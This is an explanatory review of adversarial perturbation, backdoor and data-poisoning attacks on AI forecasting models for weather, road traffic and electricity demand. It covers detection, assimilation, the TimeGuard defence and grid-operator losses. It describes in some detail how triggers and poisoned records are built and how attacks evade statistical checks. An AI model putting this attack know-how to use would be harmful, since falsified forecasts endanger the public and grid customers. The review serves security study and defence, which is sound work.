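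The definition of "extreme" limits what the results show about warnings. For each grid point, the researchers found the largest departure from normal in every year, took the 99th percentile of those maxima, and averaged the result over the globe to get one threshold per variable. Weather services set their thresholds locally, since a wind that is alarming in one city can be routine in another. Imgrund and colleagues write that the false extremes would trigger early-warning systems, but they measured only the change in the forecast. They did not run a warning system or measure the losses from decisions based on the altered forecast.

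The largest shifts might also raise suspicion, because a forecaster who sees a city 25 °C warmer than in the previous forecast will probably look for a fault. An attacker who wanted the forecast to be believed would aim for a temperature nearer the warning threshold, which also needs less noise.

### A cyclone, a heat wave and Hurricane Katrina

Hiding a real disaster could do more harm than inventing one. The researchers tried to hide three historical disasters by altering the data two and a half days before each peak, while staying within the 0.25% cap.

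Cyclone Amphan brought heavy rain and flooding to Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. GenCast's original forecast correctly predicted the rain. In the altered forecast, the storm dropped its rain over the sea and weakened before reaching land, leaving the target region dry. In the intermediate steps, the storm seemed to dissipate plausibly, so a forecaster would have had no obvious reason to doubt them.

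The attack on the 2006 European heat wave was clumsier. It targeted the eastern part of the hot area but also removed the extreme heat from neighbouring areas. It produced forecasts of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which anyone on duty would have questioned during a record-breaking summer. The researchers suggest that aiming for a specific mild temperature, instead of the lowest possible one, would avoid this.

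For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the attack lowered the forecast wind at the original landfall and raised it at another place, which moved the predicted track away from New Orleans. The track followed the storm's lowest air pressure, although the attack had targeted only wind, so the false storm's wind and pressure were at least partly consistent with each other.

Imgrund and colleagues chose these three cases and report no success rate. In a poster, they nevertheless claim that a single satellite can "reliably control any aspect of the weather forecast", which goes well beyond what they tested.

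*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set of cyclones. It uses GraphCast, another Google model, with software that picks out cyclone tracks from its forecasts. Across 285 cyclones, the attack produced about 56% of the intended false tracks, counting a track as a success if at least half of its points matched. That figure is for changes to GraphCast's finished forecast, so the attacker would need access to the forecasting centre's output. The paper also describes a version that alters the input, but it allows changes of up to three standard deviations in a variable, far more than the GenCast cap.

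### Looking for the false data

Weather centres already screen observations with checks like those that would have flagged the Paris spikes. Imgrund and colleagues argue that these checks would miss their changes. They are surely right about individual readings, because a check that flags a difference of 3 °C will not flag one of 0.07 °C.

They therefore tried a statistical test on the weather state as a whole, which checks whether the total variance, or spread, of the errors is higher than usual. They assumed that the defender knows the normal amount of noise exactly and that it never changes. Even so, the test would catch at most about 3% of the attacks, as the table shows. It would catch the two older attacks more than 95% of the time in five of the six comparisons, mainly because those attacks need more noise.

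A real defender would know less than this one, but could also choose a better test. The attacker chooses the pattern of changes for its effect on the forecast, and it might show up as winds that do not fit the air pressure, even when the total amount of noise looks normal. The researchers accept that checks for physical inconsistencies might do better, but point out that genuine extreme weather is unusual by definition, so any sensitive check will produce false alarms.

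Research on other models gives some support for detecting attacks by looking for patterns. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) tried existing attacks on a smaller weather model for North America. Random noise was poor at producing the forecast they wanted. Calculated changes worked, but they disturbed the usual similarity between neighbouring places, which could reveal an attack. Deng and colleagues then designed an attack that disturbs the data less, so a defence that relies on this clue alone may not stay effective for long. The detection rate of about 3% applies to one test against one attack.

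### From the weather map back to the satellite

The experiment skipped assimilation, the step that creates the analysis GenCast takes as input. Assimilation dilutes a false reading, but an attacker needs to change the analysis so little that dilution may not prevent the attack. In the example with ten thermometers, an attacker has to falsify one reading by 1 °C to move the estimate by 0.07 °C. A 1 °C change is half the instrument's typical error, and no simple check would flag it.

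The shape of the changes is probably a bigger obstacle. In the experiment, the attacker could change each of more than five million values separately in each of GenCast's two input states. An attacker falsifying satellite data would not have that control, because the instruments measure radiation, from which the assimilation system infers temperature and humidity. One false measurement would therefore alter several values together, in combinations that depend on the satellite's path, the other observations and the rules of the assimilation. The attacker may be able to produce some useful false patterns this way, but may not be able to produce the most effective ones. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their cap is conservative. That may well be true of the amount of noise, but it does not show that one satellite could produce the pattern.

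Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much of such a signal survives assimilation. A fairly direct test would be to falsify one satellite's archived readings within their normal error, run the full assimilation, and give the resulting analysis to GenCast. Until someone does this, the claim about a single satellite is an estimate based on averages.

The published method starts from the true weather states, which a real attacker would not have while the satellite was still collecting data. Imgrund and colleagues suggest using predicted states instead. Weather centres also issue new forecasts continually, so a hidden cyclone could reappear in the next run unless the attacker kept falsifying the data. The researchers acknowledge this, but add that false data might build up over time because each analysis draws on the previous forecast. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

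Keeping the model secret would make attacks harder, at least for a while. Attacks without inside knowledge usually need many trials, and 1,000 trials would take 500 days on a system that accepts new data every 12 hours. An attacker might instead build an imitation of the model from its published forecasts. The experiment did not test whether changes calculated on one model also work on another.

### Ensembles and a second model

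An ensemble can average out errors that differ from run to run, but a false starting state is the same in every run. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports on research at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology that shows this problem. All members of a GenCast ensemble start from the same state and differ only in the noise added later, whereas ECMWF's physics-based ensemble also varies the starting state. The forecasts in the attack experiment were already medians of five members, so running more from the same state would probably help little. Starting GenCast from several slightly different states, which the experiment did not test, might help more if the false pattern depends on the exact state for which the attacker calculated it.

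Running a physics-based model alongside GenCast is a more promising check. The attack searches for changes that make GenCast overreact, and there is no particular reason a model built on physical equations would overreact to the same ones. The changes would still have some effect on a physics-based forecast, because the atmosphere is chaotic, but the researchers did not measure that effect.

Imgrund and colleagues consider this check inadequate. They argue that if the physics-based model is run only when the AI model predicts an extreme, it will not be run when the AI model misses a disaster. This objection is sound, but only for services that don't run both models every time. ECMWF runs both, and *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compares wind forecasts from its two ensembles, each with 50 members. In the Amphan case, one forecast would have shown torrential rain and the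 other a dry coast.

Their other objection is harder to answer. The two models often disagree when there has been no attack, so a disagreement does not prove one. AI models have also sometimes predicted extremes earlier and more accurately. ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, is 12 to 24 hours ahead of the physics-based one in medium-range skill, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). A forecaster might therefore believe the wrong model. For wind near the ground, though, the 2026 comparison found three regions in which the physics-based ensemble did better at more stations than the AI ensemble did, so it would be unwise to trust either by default.

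Both ECMWF models also start from the same analysis. Comparing them can reveal that the AI model overreacts to a tiny error, but if a large false observation gets through assimilation, both forecasts will start with that error and may agree. Running both therefore protects better against a fragile model than against bad data. Swissinfo's *Swiss study finds AI fails to predict extreme weather events* reports that Roland Potthast, who heads the models department at Germany's weather service, favours combining the two approaches. He was talking about record-breaking weather, not sabotage, but the same combination would help with both.

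### A weaker result from FourCastNet

In *Forecasting Fails* (December 2025), Arif, Chen and colleagues presented WAAPO, an attack on FourCastNet, an older AI weather model. They too assumed full knowledge of the model and altered ERA5 data directly, without testing assimilation. Starting from the first sample of 2018, they tried to make the next day's forecast resemble the weather expected five days ahead. One version altered only temperature, and another only the temperature over South America. Penalties in the search discouraged unrealistic values and abrupt changes between neighbouring points.

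The global version came close to its target. The South American version changed the forecast in the right place, but the temperatures there missed the researchers' target. They suspect that the model mixes information between regions, which dilutes a local change. If so, an attacker who can alter observations in only one area would have a harder task than one who can alter them worldwide.

Arif and colleagues describe their changes as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates, but the changes were smaller only in total, and the typical altered value changed by more than the noise. The total size was 0.565 times that of the noise for the global version and 0.105 times for the South American one. These ratios are misleading because the noise covered all 20 variables and the attack covered one. Per altered value, the typical global change was √20 × 0.565, or about 2.5 times the noise.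 Over South America, the attack altered 60,000 of about 20.8 million values, so the typical change there was √346 × 0.105, or about twice the noise.

The changes look even larger in degrees. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, apparently in units of each variable's normal spread. According to figures in *FABLE*, the spread of surface temperature in ERA5 is about 21 °C across places and seasons. The typical changes would then be roughly 12 to 16 °C, which a comparison with neighbouring stations or the previous forecast should catch. WAAPO is further evidence that AI weather models respond strongly to calculated changes, but it does little to show that the changes could go unnoticed. The GenCast study provides much stronger evidence of that.

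### How meteorologists see the risk

Imgrund and colleagues told GenCast's developers about the attack. They recommend delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources can be fully trusted. Weather services have not followed this advice, and ECMWF upgraded its AI ensemble in May 2026.

The closest thing to a reply from the profession is a July 2026 opinion article, *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising*, in which Kuglitsch, Dramsch and colleagues (2026) describe the risks as "relatively manageable for now". One of them, Jesper Dramsch, works on AIFS at ECMWF. They expect human monitoring or existing statistical methods to catch most tampering at a single station. They worry more about someone remotely shifting the readings at many stations, each by a plausible amount. Careful checks take hours or days, and forecasts have to go out on schedule.

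The article describes possible attackers, including traders who want to move electricity prices and a state that wants to trigger or suppress a warning. It calls for continuous monitoring of stations, tests of AI models against deliberate attacks, and better communication between the people who run instruments and those who use the forecasts. These measures seem more proportionate than a general delay, given how much of the route from satellite to forecast remains untested. The article is still expert judgement, and it does not estimate how often existing checks would succeed.

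Real attacks provide little evidence about the effect of small false observations. In 2014, hackers compromised four websites of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and temporarily disrupted satellite imagery. The incident confirms that attackers can reach weather systems, but its known effect was an interruption, which staff notice at once, rather than a subtle change to the data.

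### Forecasting without an analysis

ECMWF is now testing a prototype that goes from observations to a forecast without an analysis, the step on which much of this argument depends. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the system, AI-DOP (short for direct observation prediction). Its developers trained it only on observations, not on a reanalysis such as ERA5. To make a forecast, it works through the latest 30 hours of readings in six-hour windows. ECMWF runs two versions every day, with grid spacings of about 100 km and 30 km, and can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest observations arriving.

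Imgrund and colleagues foresaw that, with an AI model that runs all the way from observations to forecast, an attacker could search for harmful changes to individual readings. An attacker with full knowledge of such a model would no longer need to guess how 4D-Var assimilation might reshape a false pattern. The forecast would also lose the safeguard that assimilation provides.

Some of the protection would remain. The prototype takes its observations from the same processing system that supplies 4D-Var, and training on real observations may teach a model to give little weight to odd readings, though ECMWF lists real-time quality control among the remaining challenges. The attacker would also be more limited, because controlling one satellite would allow changes only to that satellite's readings. The prototype currently uses only some of the available observations, which gives an attacker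 fewer sources to target but also leaves fewer genuine readings to outweigh a false one.

Staff could also check the existing forecasts against direct forecasts, which use the same observations but not the analysis. A false reading might therefore affect the two systems differently, and a large disagreement would give staff a reason to investigate.

They would also make the single-satellite claim much easier to test. Researchers could falsify one instrument's archived readings within its normal error, leave the others unchanged, and count how often a forecast crosses a real warning threshold. Running the same days with unaltered data would show how often any filter meant to stop the attack wrongly flags genuine readings.

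## Poisoned training data in time-series forecasting

Many forecasting models learn from public archives, such as California's road traffic records, and anyone who can change an archive may be able to change the models trained on it. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether an attacker could use this access to plant a backdoor in a forecaster. They falsify a copy of the archive, train a model on it, and check whether the model looks normal until the trigger appears. It usually does, but the attackers in these tests have far more access than someone who can only tamper with a sensor, for example by placing a heater beside a thermometer.

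Alfeld, Zhu and Barford studied a simpler attack some years earlier in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (2016), which covers linear models that forecast each value as a weighted sum of the values before it. Despite the title, the attack is input manipulation that changes only the most recent values. The effect lasts because the model uses its own forecasts as inputs to later ones. If a model adds 0.8 of the latest value to 0.2 of the one before, raising the latest value by 10 raises the next three forecasts by 8, 8.4 and about 8.3. In *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks* (2017), the same researchers calculated the forecaster's best response to the worst such attack. On ten futures markets, this response cut the forecaster's losses by 78 to 97%. The calculation assumes that the fitted model is sound, which may not be true if the model has a backdoor.

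### Planting a backdoor in traffic records

In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented what they believe is the first backdoor attack on forecasts of several related series. One of their datasets, PEMS03, holds three months of readings taken every five minutes by 358 road sensors in California. The models use the last 12 readings (one hour) from every sensor to forecast the next 12. In the threat model, the attacker can rewrite the training archive and later alter live readings, but does not control the training.

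The researchers first fit an ordinary model and find the moments it forecasts worst, because their trials showed that backdoors are easiest to plant there. They select 3% of the time steps this way, along with 30% of the sensors. Just before each selected moment, they overwrite four readings with the trigger, a small fluctuation around the previous level. They overwrite the next seven readings with the target pattern, the false future they want the model to predict, such as a cone-shaped rise and fall. A separate network designs the triggers by testing them against a stand-in forecaster, and the victim then trains a model on the altered archive in the usual way. The attack can work even if the victim's model differs in type from the stand-in.

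The 3% figure understates the tampering. The training part of PEMS03 has about 15,700 time steps, so 3% is about 470 time steps, and for each one the attacker overwrites 11 readings per selected sensor. If these stretches never overlapped, the attacker would rewrite a third of the training record at each of the 107 selected sensors, or about 10% of all the training data. The real share is probably lower, since badly forecast time steps tend to come in runs, which would make the stretches overlap. The attack also worked at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, though less well.

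### Why ordinary accuracy checks pass

Suppose a road sensor counts about 100 cars every five minutes, and a sound model forecasts the next count with an average error of 5. In several places in the archive, an attacker changes a stretch such as

100, 99, 101, 98, 102

to

100, 103, 97, 103, 140.

The trigger is the small fluctuation 103, 97, 103, and the target is the jump to 140. A flexible model fitted to this archive learns to forecast 140 after that fluctuation and about 100 otherwise.

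The agency then checks the model on 1,000 forecasts from a later, clean period. If the wobble occurs by chance in two of them, the model misses those by 40, and its average error is

(998 × 5 + 2 × 40) ÷ 1,000 = 5.07.

Nobody would reject a model for an error of 5.07 instead of 5.

Testing on records from the poisoned archive is even worse, because it can lead an agency that compares models on accuracy to pick the backdoored one over a sound one. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 test cases contain the wobble followed by a false 140. The backdoored model forecasts them about as well as the rest, so its average error stays near 5. The sound model misses them by about 40, which raises its average error to (970 × 5 + 30 × 40) ÷ 1,000 = 6.05.

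### Measuring whether a backdoor works

Researchers therefore use two measures:

clean error = average of |forecast − actual value|, on unaltered inputs

distance from target = average of |forecast − target pattern|, on inputs with the trigger

An attack succeeds when both are low. The table gives Lin and colleagues' results for the cone-shaped target, averaged over three forecasting models (TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer). The first three datasets record road traffic, in vehicles per five minutes. The other two come from a weather station and an electricity transformer (ETTm1). "Random" is a cruder attack that uses random noise as the trigger.

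| Dataset | Clean error, no poisoning | Clean error, BackTime | Distance from target, no poisoning | Distance, random | Distance, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

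On PEMS03, the poisoned models' forecasts matched the attacker's target about as closely as they normally matched real traffic. The distance from the target fell by 44 to 84% across the five datasets. These percentages may slightly overstate the backdoor's effect, because the "no poisoning" distances come from inputs without the trigger, and the trigger might move even an unpoisoned model's forecasts towards the target.

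The clean errors are weaker evidence than the argument needs. The weather forecasts appear to have improved by a third after poisoning. Poisoning is unlikely to have caused this, so the results probably vary a good deal between training runs. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) later repeated the attack on PEMS03 with a slightly different set of models and found almost no difference, with an average clean error of 17.61, compared with 17.58 for models trained on unpoisoned data.

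The design of the trigger seems to matter less than the falsified readings that follow it. In four of the five datasets, random triggers achieved at least three quarters of BackTime's reduction in distance. In the replication, they outperformed BackTime on one model, TimesNet, with a distance of 19.4 against 22.7. An attacker who can alter the archive may therefore not need much skill.

Lin and colleagues also ran two anomaly detectors, trained on clean data, on the poisoned archives. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random altered segment as more suspicious than a random unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were poor, ranging from 0.50 to 0.65. However, the test covered only two detectors, and the replication team later found a clue that both had missed.

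Neither measure captures decision loss. Lin and colleagues give traffic lights as a possible target, since Google's Project Green Light uses forecasts to help time them, but they did not test whether a false forecast would change a signal. (Research on electricity demand has aimed backdoors at the grid's costs directly.)

### Longer forecasts and delayed effects

BackTime's forecasts cover 12 steps. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the attack to 720 steps, which is 30 days of hourly data. A short trigger's influence normally fades over such a long forecast, so BadTime splits the trigger between several related variables and places each piece at the delay at which that variable is most closely related to the target. Temperature, for example, can affect electricity demand several hours later. BadTime also gives the poisoned examples extra weight during training, because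 a few false readings among hundreds of genuine ones would otherwise have little effect.

Xiang and colleagues' BadTime attack poisons 10% of the training samples by default, though they report that 1% is enough. The model's error on clean data changed by less than 1% on average, and the distance between its forecasts and the attacker's target was 57% smaller than with BackTime. The comparison slightly favors BadTime because its attacker runs the training, while the BackTime attacker only supplies data for it.

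In BackTime, the false pattern always begins immediately after the trigger. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Immediate Activation*, let the pattern start later, with a different delay for each variable. The trigger encodes the delay. They assume the attacker knows the training data but not the type of model the victim will use.

They illustrate the idea with an attacker who inserts a trigger at about 18:00 to produce false congestion forecasts for a main road an hour later and for the streets around metro stations after two and a half hours. The experiments don't cover delays that long if the data consist of five-minute readings, as in PEMS03. Xiang and colleagues say the attack covers forecasts of at most 12 steps, which would be one hour. A seven-step pattern like BackTime's would fit into that hour only if it started within the first 25 minutes. This evidence makes delays of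 a few steps plausible, but the rush-hour attack is still hypothetical.

### How much the attacker must control

Nguyen and colleagues object that *BadTime* assumes control of every input variable and of the whole training process, which they consider unrealistic because the variables usually come from many separate sources. The objection about variables does not fit the current text of *BadTime*, in which the attacker adds the trigger to 30% of the variables by default. The objection about training still holds, because *BadTime* assumes that the victim sends its data to an outside company for training and that the attacker controls that company.

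This threat is reasonable to test because public agencies do outsource modelling, but it differs from a poisoned public archive. The agency also still has its own clean data, which it could use to repair the model. Xiang and colleagues found that further training on half of the training data removed the backdoor almost entirely, which none of the other defences they tried did. However, an agency able to retrain the model might not have outsourced the work.

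An attacker using BackTime needs extensive control over the data, though none over training. In the PEMS03 test, the attacker has to falsify the archive for 107 sensors and later write the trigger into their live readings. The Colorado conspirators damaged at least 16 weather stations by hand, so an attack on 107 sensors would almost certainly have to go through the data feed. Someone with that access could skip the backdoor and falsify the live readings to show a traffic jam. A backdoor's advantage is that the live change can be small enough to escape notice, but the attacker has to weigh that against the work of poisoning the archive months earlier.

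Poisoning a copy of the archive looks easier. Liu and colleagues consider organisations that train private models on public or purchased data, which someone may have altered along the way. An agency can guard against this by comparing its copy with the publisher's original, which would reveal every altered reading. The comparison would not help if someone falsified the readings before publication, as happened in Xi'an.

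### Training around the poisoned records

Nguyen and colleagues first tried 13 existing defences, designed mainly for classifiers such as image-recognition models. Most made little difference. Some discard whole suspicious-looking time windows, but if 70% of a window's sensors are untouched, their readings hide the signs of tampering. Others look for examples with unusual training errors, but in forecasting, the errors on poisoned and clean windows soon become similar. Checks on live inputs did little better than guessing and made forecasting about 4 to 100 times slower. The best of the 13, called PDB, helped somewhat but needed data known to be clean.

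Their own defence, TimeGuard, needs no such set. It tries to train the model only on records that are probably genuine:

1. It judges each sensor separately, so it can use a time window at one sensor and exclude the same window at another.
2. It trains a second model to work backwards, reconstructing the past from the future. The attacker has linked the trigger to the target, but not the target to the trigger. In the invented traffic series, 140 cars would normally follow a gradual climb, so the backward model would expect a climb and miss the wobble. TimeGuard keeps the 20% of windows that this model reconstructs best.
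3. It compares each window with the 20 or 32 windows most similar to it. Poisoned windows tend to be near copies of one another, so it keeps the 20% with the least similar neighbours.
4. It trains the forecaster for 10 rounds on the windows that passed both tests.
5. Over another 90 rounds, it gradually admits more windows, up to half of the total. It shortlists those with the least similar neighbours and admits the ones that the forecaster already predicts best.

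The third step uses a weakness that is hard for an attacker to avoid. Nguyen and colleagues analyse a simplified forecaster that averages past outcomes, giving more weight to past situations that resemble the present one. In this forecaster, a few poisoned examples can outweigh thousands of genuine ones only if they resemble the triggered input much more closely, which also makes them resemble each other. The proof doesn't cover the neural networks used in the experiments, but the experimental results are consistent with it. When the researchers made the attack disguise this similarity and fit the backward model better, the backdoor became slightly weaker even without a defence.

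### What TimeGuard achieved

A defence succeeds if the clean error is low and the distance from the target is *high*. The table gives averages over three forecasting models, before and after adding TimeGuard. "Disguised BackTime" is the attack adapted to evade TimeGuard, and GBA is a traffic dataset with 2,352 sensors.

| Dataset and attack | Clean error | Change | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
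| PEMS03, BackTime | 17.61 → 18.05 | +3% | 14.2 → 39.3 |
| PEMS03, disguised BackTime | 18.79 → 18.44 | −2% | 15.3 → 30.6 |
| PEMS03, BadTime | 21.70 → 19.33 | −11% | 20.9 → 38.1 |
| Weather, BackTime | 10.77 → 10.72 | 0% | 15.9 → 66.5 |
| ETTm1, BackTime | 1.11 → 1.27 | +14% | 0.81 → 1.44 |
| GBA, BackTime | 30.64 → 33.33 | +9% | 35.0 → 67.7 |

Nguyen and colleagues combine the two measures into one rating:

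rating = ½ × (1 + gain − cost)

The gain is 1 minus the distance before the defence divided by the distance after it, and the penalty is 1 minus the clean error before the defence divided by the clean error after it. Negative values of either count as zero. For BackTime on PEMS03, the gain is 1 − 14.2 ÷ 39.3 = 0.64 and the penalty is 1 − 17.61 ÷ 18.05 = 0.02, so the rating is 0.81. A defence that changed nothing would score 0.5. On ETTm1, TimeGuard scored 0.652, barely above PDB's 0.648, though PDB used clean data.

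The rating does not account for forecasts that are far from both the attacker's target and the truth. Against random triggers on PEMS03, TimeGuard raised the distance from the target to 104.7. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary forecast was only 35.6 from a target of the same shape. If the two experiments are comparable, the defended forecasts were on average at least 69 vehicles away from ordinary ones. The defence may then have removed the backdoor while the trigger still disrupted the forecast. Nguyen and colleagues show an example in which the defended model partly recovers the true trend, but the rating does not measure that recovery. For a traffic agency, the error against real traffic when the trigger is present would be more useful.

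The abstract of *TimeGuard* puts the loss of clean accuracy within 5%, which holds for the main tests on PEMS03 but not for ETTm1 or GBA. The loss also depends on the model. SimpleTM's clean error on GBA rose by 22%. The loss of accuracy when there is no attack matters most to agencies, since that is presumably the usual situation. On unpoisoned PEMS03 data, TimeGuard raised the average error by 1.8%, and by 6.5% for FEDformer. Training took 1.58 times as long on PEMS03 and 3.5 times as long on GBA, but the trained model runs at its normal speed.

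TimeGuard leaves out half the windows at each sensor, and in the last stage it favours those the model already forecasts well. It may therefore exclude genuine records of accidents or storms, when public forecasts often matter most. The experiments did not measure accuracy on such events separately, so a loss of accuracy there might not show up in the averages.

### Attacks it has not faced

Nguyen and colleagues cite the delayed attack by Liu and colleagues but did not test TimeGuard against it. That test would be useful because TimeGuard, when comparing windows, gives most weight to readings close to the boundary between past and future. A reading five steps from the boundary gets less than 5% of the maximum weight, so a false pattern that starts late would contribute little to the comparison. TimeGuard might still detect the attack from its trigger.

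The tests of the defence against BadTime used only PEMS03 and only inserted the trigger into data that the defender then used for training. They did not cover outsourced training, the threat for which Xiang and colleagues designed the attack. A defence that works during training cannot protect an agency if the attacker runs the training. The tests of BackTime with longer forecasts stopped at 48 steps, compared with BadTime's 720, and BackTime was already weakening at that length.

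An attacker could also choose a trigger and target that resemble common traffic patterns, such as a steady rise. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a defence would then either discard many genuine records or keep the poisoned ones. They recommend combining TimeGuard with other security measures, including checks on where the data came from.

### No reported case in public use

All the backdoors in these papers are experimental, and no paper reports one in a deployed public forecast. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agency might attribute one bad forecast to chance.

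Finding a backdoor in a trained model is a different problem from training a reliable model on poisoned data. Nguyen and colleagues describe a competition in which entrants try to reconstruct the triggers hidden in forecasting models for space operations. The organisers provide clean data and clean models of the same design for comparison. A public agency that suspected a backdoor in its own forecasting model would first have to obtain an archive of data it could trust and train a clean model itself.

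## Attacks and lockdown drift in electricity demand forecasting

The backdoor tests on traffic records examine only the forecast. In electricity, several research groups have also simulated what a grid operator would do with a falsified forecast. The 2020 lockdowns exposed real demand forecasts to sudden drift, so failures caused by attacks and by drift can be compared in the same kind of system.

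### How a forecast decides which plants run

Many power plants take hours to start, so a grid operator decides a day ahead which ones to run, a step called unit commitment. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, simulate it in the usual way. A program takes the forecast of demand, or "load", for each hour and chooses the cheapest set of plants that can meet it with some reserve, given the capacity of the lines and how fast each plant can change its output. The next day, a second program adjusts the running plants to actual demand. If they can't meet it, the operator cuts off some customers, which is called load shedding.

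Suppose actual demand is 1,000 MW for an hour, and the operator commits enough generating capacity to meet the forecast plus 3%. Keeping capacity ready costs £20 per MW for the hour, and each megawatt-hour that customers don't receive costs them £10,000. Both prices are invented, but the second is normally far higher than the first. With a perfect forecast, the operator commits 1,030 MW.

A forecast of 1,050 MW commits 1,081.5 MW. The decision loss is the cost of the extra plant:

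51.5 × £20 = £1,030.

A forecast of 950 MW commits only 978.5 MW, which leaves customers 21.5 MW short. Subtracting the £1,030 saved on plant, the loss is

21.5 × £10,000 − £1,030 = £213,970.

Both forecasts are wrong by 50 MW, but the low one costs about 200 times as much. The operator could reduce the loss by importing power or starting a fast gas turbine. A smaller error might do no harm, because the reserve prevents a shortage unless the forecast is below about 971 MW.

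### False temperatures and poisoned records

Electricity demand depends heavily on the weather, and operators often get their temperature forecasts from an outside service. Chen, Tan and colleagues tested input manipulation attacks that alter those temperatures. Their attacker does not know the forecasting model's parameters but can submit inputs and see the resulting forecasts. The researchers consider such access plausible because some companies sell demand forecasting as a service.

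The attacker raises one temperature slightly, then lowers it slightly, and compares the two forecasts:

slope ≈ [f(x + δ) − f(x − δ)] ÷ 2δ

Here f is the forecast, x is the temperature and δ is the small change. The slope shows which way to push that temperature. The attacker moves all the temperatures a small step in the harmful direction and repeats this without exceeding a set limit.

The model was a neural network trained on Swiss demand, which mostly lay between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. Its average error on accurate data was 1.58%. Changing temperatures by at most 1 °F (0.6 °C) moved some hourly forecasts by more than 500 MW, and changes of up to 5 °F (2.8 °C) produced errors above 1,200 MW.

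The researchers then fed the forecasts into a standard test grid with 14 connection points, or buses. With accurate inputs, the simulated operator never had to shed load. When the attacker knew the layout of the grid and could change the temperatures for every bus by up to 5 °F, the operator had to shed load on more than 100 of 122 test days. Falsifying the forecast for a single bus caused load shedding on more than 40 days. In a one-day example on a 118-bus grid, false forecasts at five or ten buses overloaded lines and cut off customers.

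The 14-bus grid had over 1.5 times as much generating capacity as the yearly peak required, so the usual problem was that the wrong plants were running. In the simulation, the operator could not start more plants on the day. Real operators also forecast demand a few hours or minutes ahead, so they could correct the plan. The result shows how much a day-ahead plan depends on its temperature data, but it probably overstates how often customers would lose power.

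Chen, Tan and colleagues limited the changes to make the attack harder to notice, but they did not test it against a detector. A check on size alone would struggle to detect changes of 2.8 °C, because ordinary forecast errors can be just as large. In the forecasting competition described in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021), the temperature forecasts given to entrants were wrong by an average of 3.0 °C in 2020. An operator could compare forecasts from two weather services, but would have to tolerate ordinary disagreements of about this size.

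In *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, Liang, He and Chen (2019) did include a detector, and they falsified the training data instead of the current inputs. They derived a formula that estimates how each change to the records would alter a fitted regression model, so an attacker can search for harmful changes without refitting the model each time. They then adapted the method to neural networks. On data from a 2012 forecasting competition, the attack corrupted the models even though software was screening the records for outliers.

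*Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) reviews later work on power grids and finds much less research on poisoning than on input manipulation. It attributes this to an assumption that training is secure. It also finds that fewer of the poisoning papers propose defences.

### Corrupting a share of the archive

The standard test of a demand forecaster's resistance to poisoning is simpler than Liang and colleagues' attack. The tester raises or lowers a random k% of the demand records by p% each, fits the model, and measures its error on accurate data from a later period. Raising the records imitates an attacker who wants the operator to waste money, and lowering them imitates one who wants a blackout.

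Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, used this test on a regression method designed to ignore false records. They fitted it to real hourly demand data from New England for 2013 and 2014, with up to 80% of the records corrupted, and tested it on 2015. This threat model assumes an attacker who can change the archive but doesn't choose records for their effect. The test didn't include a simulated grid, so it measured forecast error but not decision loss.

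In ordinary least squares, a record pulls on the fitted line in proportion to r, the amount by which the line misses it. One badly false record can therefore pull harder than many accurate ones. Song and Wang's method gives each record an adjustable correction that can absorb a large miss, at a penalty that hardly depends on the size of the correction. It follows from their formulas that the pull is

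r, if the miss is no larger than √δ

δ² ÷ r³, if it is larger

where δ is a setting chosen by the user. If √δ is 200 MW, a record that the line misses by 100 MW pulls with its full 100 MW. One missed by 400 MW pulls like a miss of 25 MW, and one missed by 1,000 MW like a miss of 1.6 MW.

Song and Wang report that this method made the forecasts substantially more resistant to corrupted records. When the data were accurate, its average error across the New England datasets was about 4.1%, practically the same as for ordinary regression. The method screens the data itself, so there was no separate detector.

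But random corruption is a fairly easy test. Song and Wang did not test their method against an attacker like Liang and colleagues', who selects changes that get past outlier screening. If someone lowered every record by the same percentage, as in the river example, there would be no outliers to ignore.

Song and Wang cite two incidents as reasons for concern: the 2015 cyberattacks on three Ukrainian power companies and a 2018 cyberattack on a major US supplier of demand forecasts. They do not say that either attacker falsified a forecast, but the 2018 case shows that forecasting companies can be targets.

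### Restoring power after a blackout

An operator restarting a local grid has less spare capacity than usual, so a small forecasting error can matter more. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, first released October 2025) simulates such a restart on a modified 123-bus grid. The operator divides the grid into four small islands, called microgrids, and reconnects customers in stages according to a demand forecast.

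The attacker again alters weather data and can query the forecasting model, but changes only a few values in the 72-hour input. The attacker finds the most influential values with a slope calculation like the one in the 2019 attack. With ten altered values, the attack increased forecast error about 2.4 times as much as a standard attack did on one type of neural network, and 3.4 times as much on another.

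The researchers attacked the forecasts for seven buses and checked whether each stage of the resulting plan would work under actual demand. The last column gives the share of demand left without power.

| Microgrid | Fewest altered values that caused failure | Stage that failed | Demand not restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | None | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.2% |
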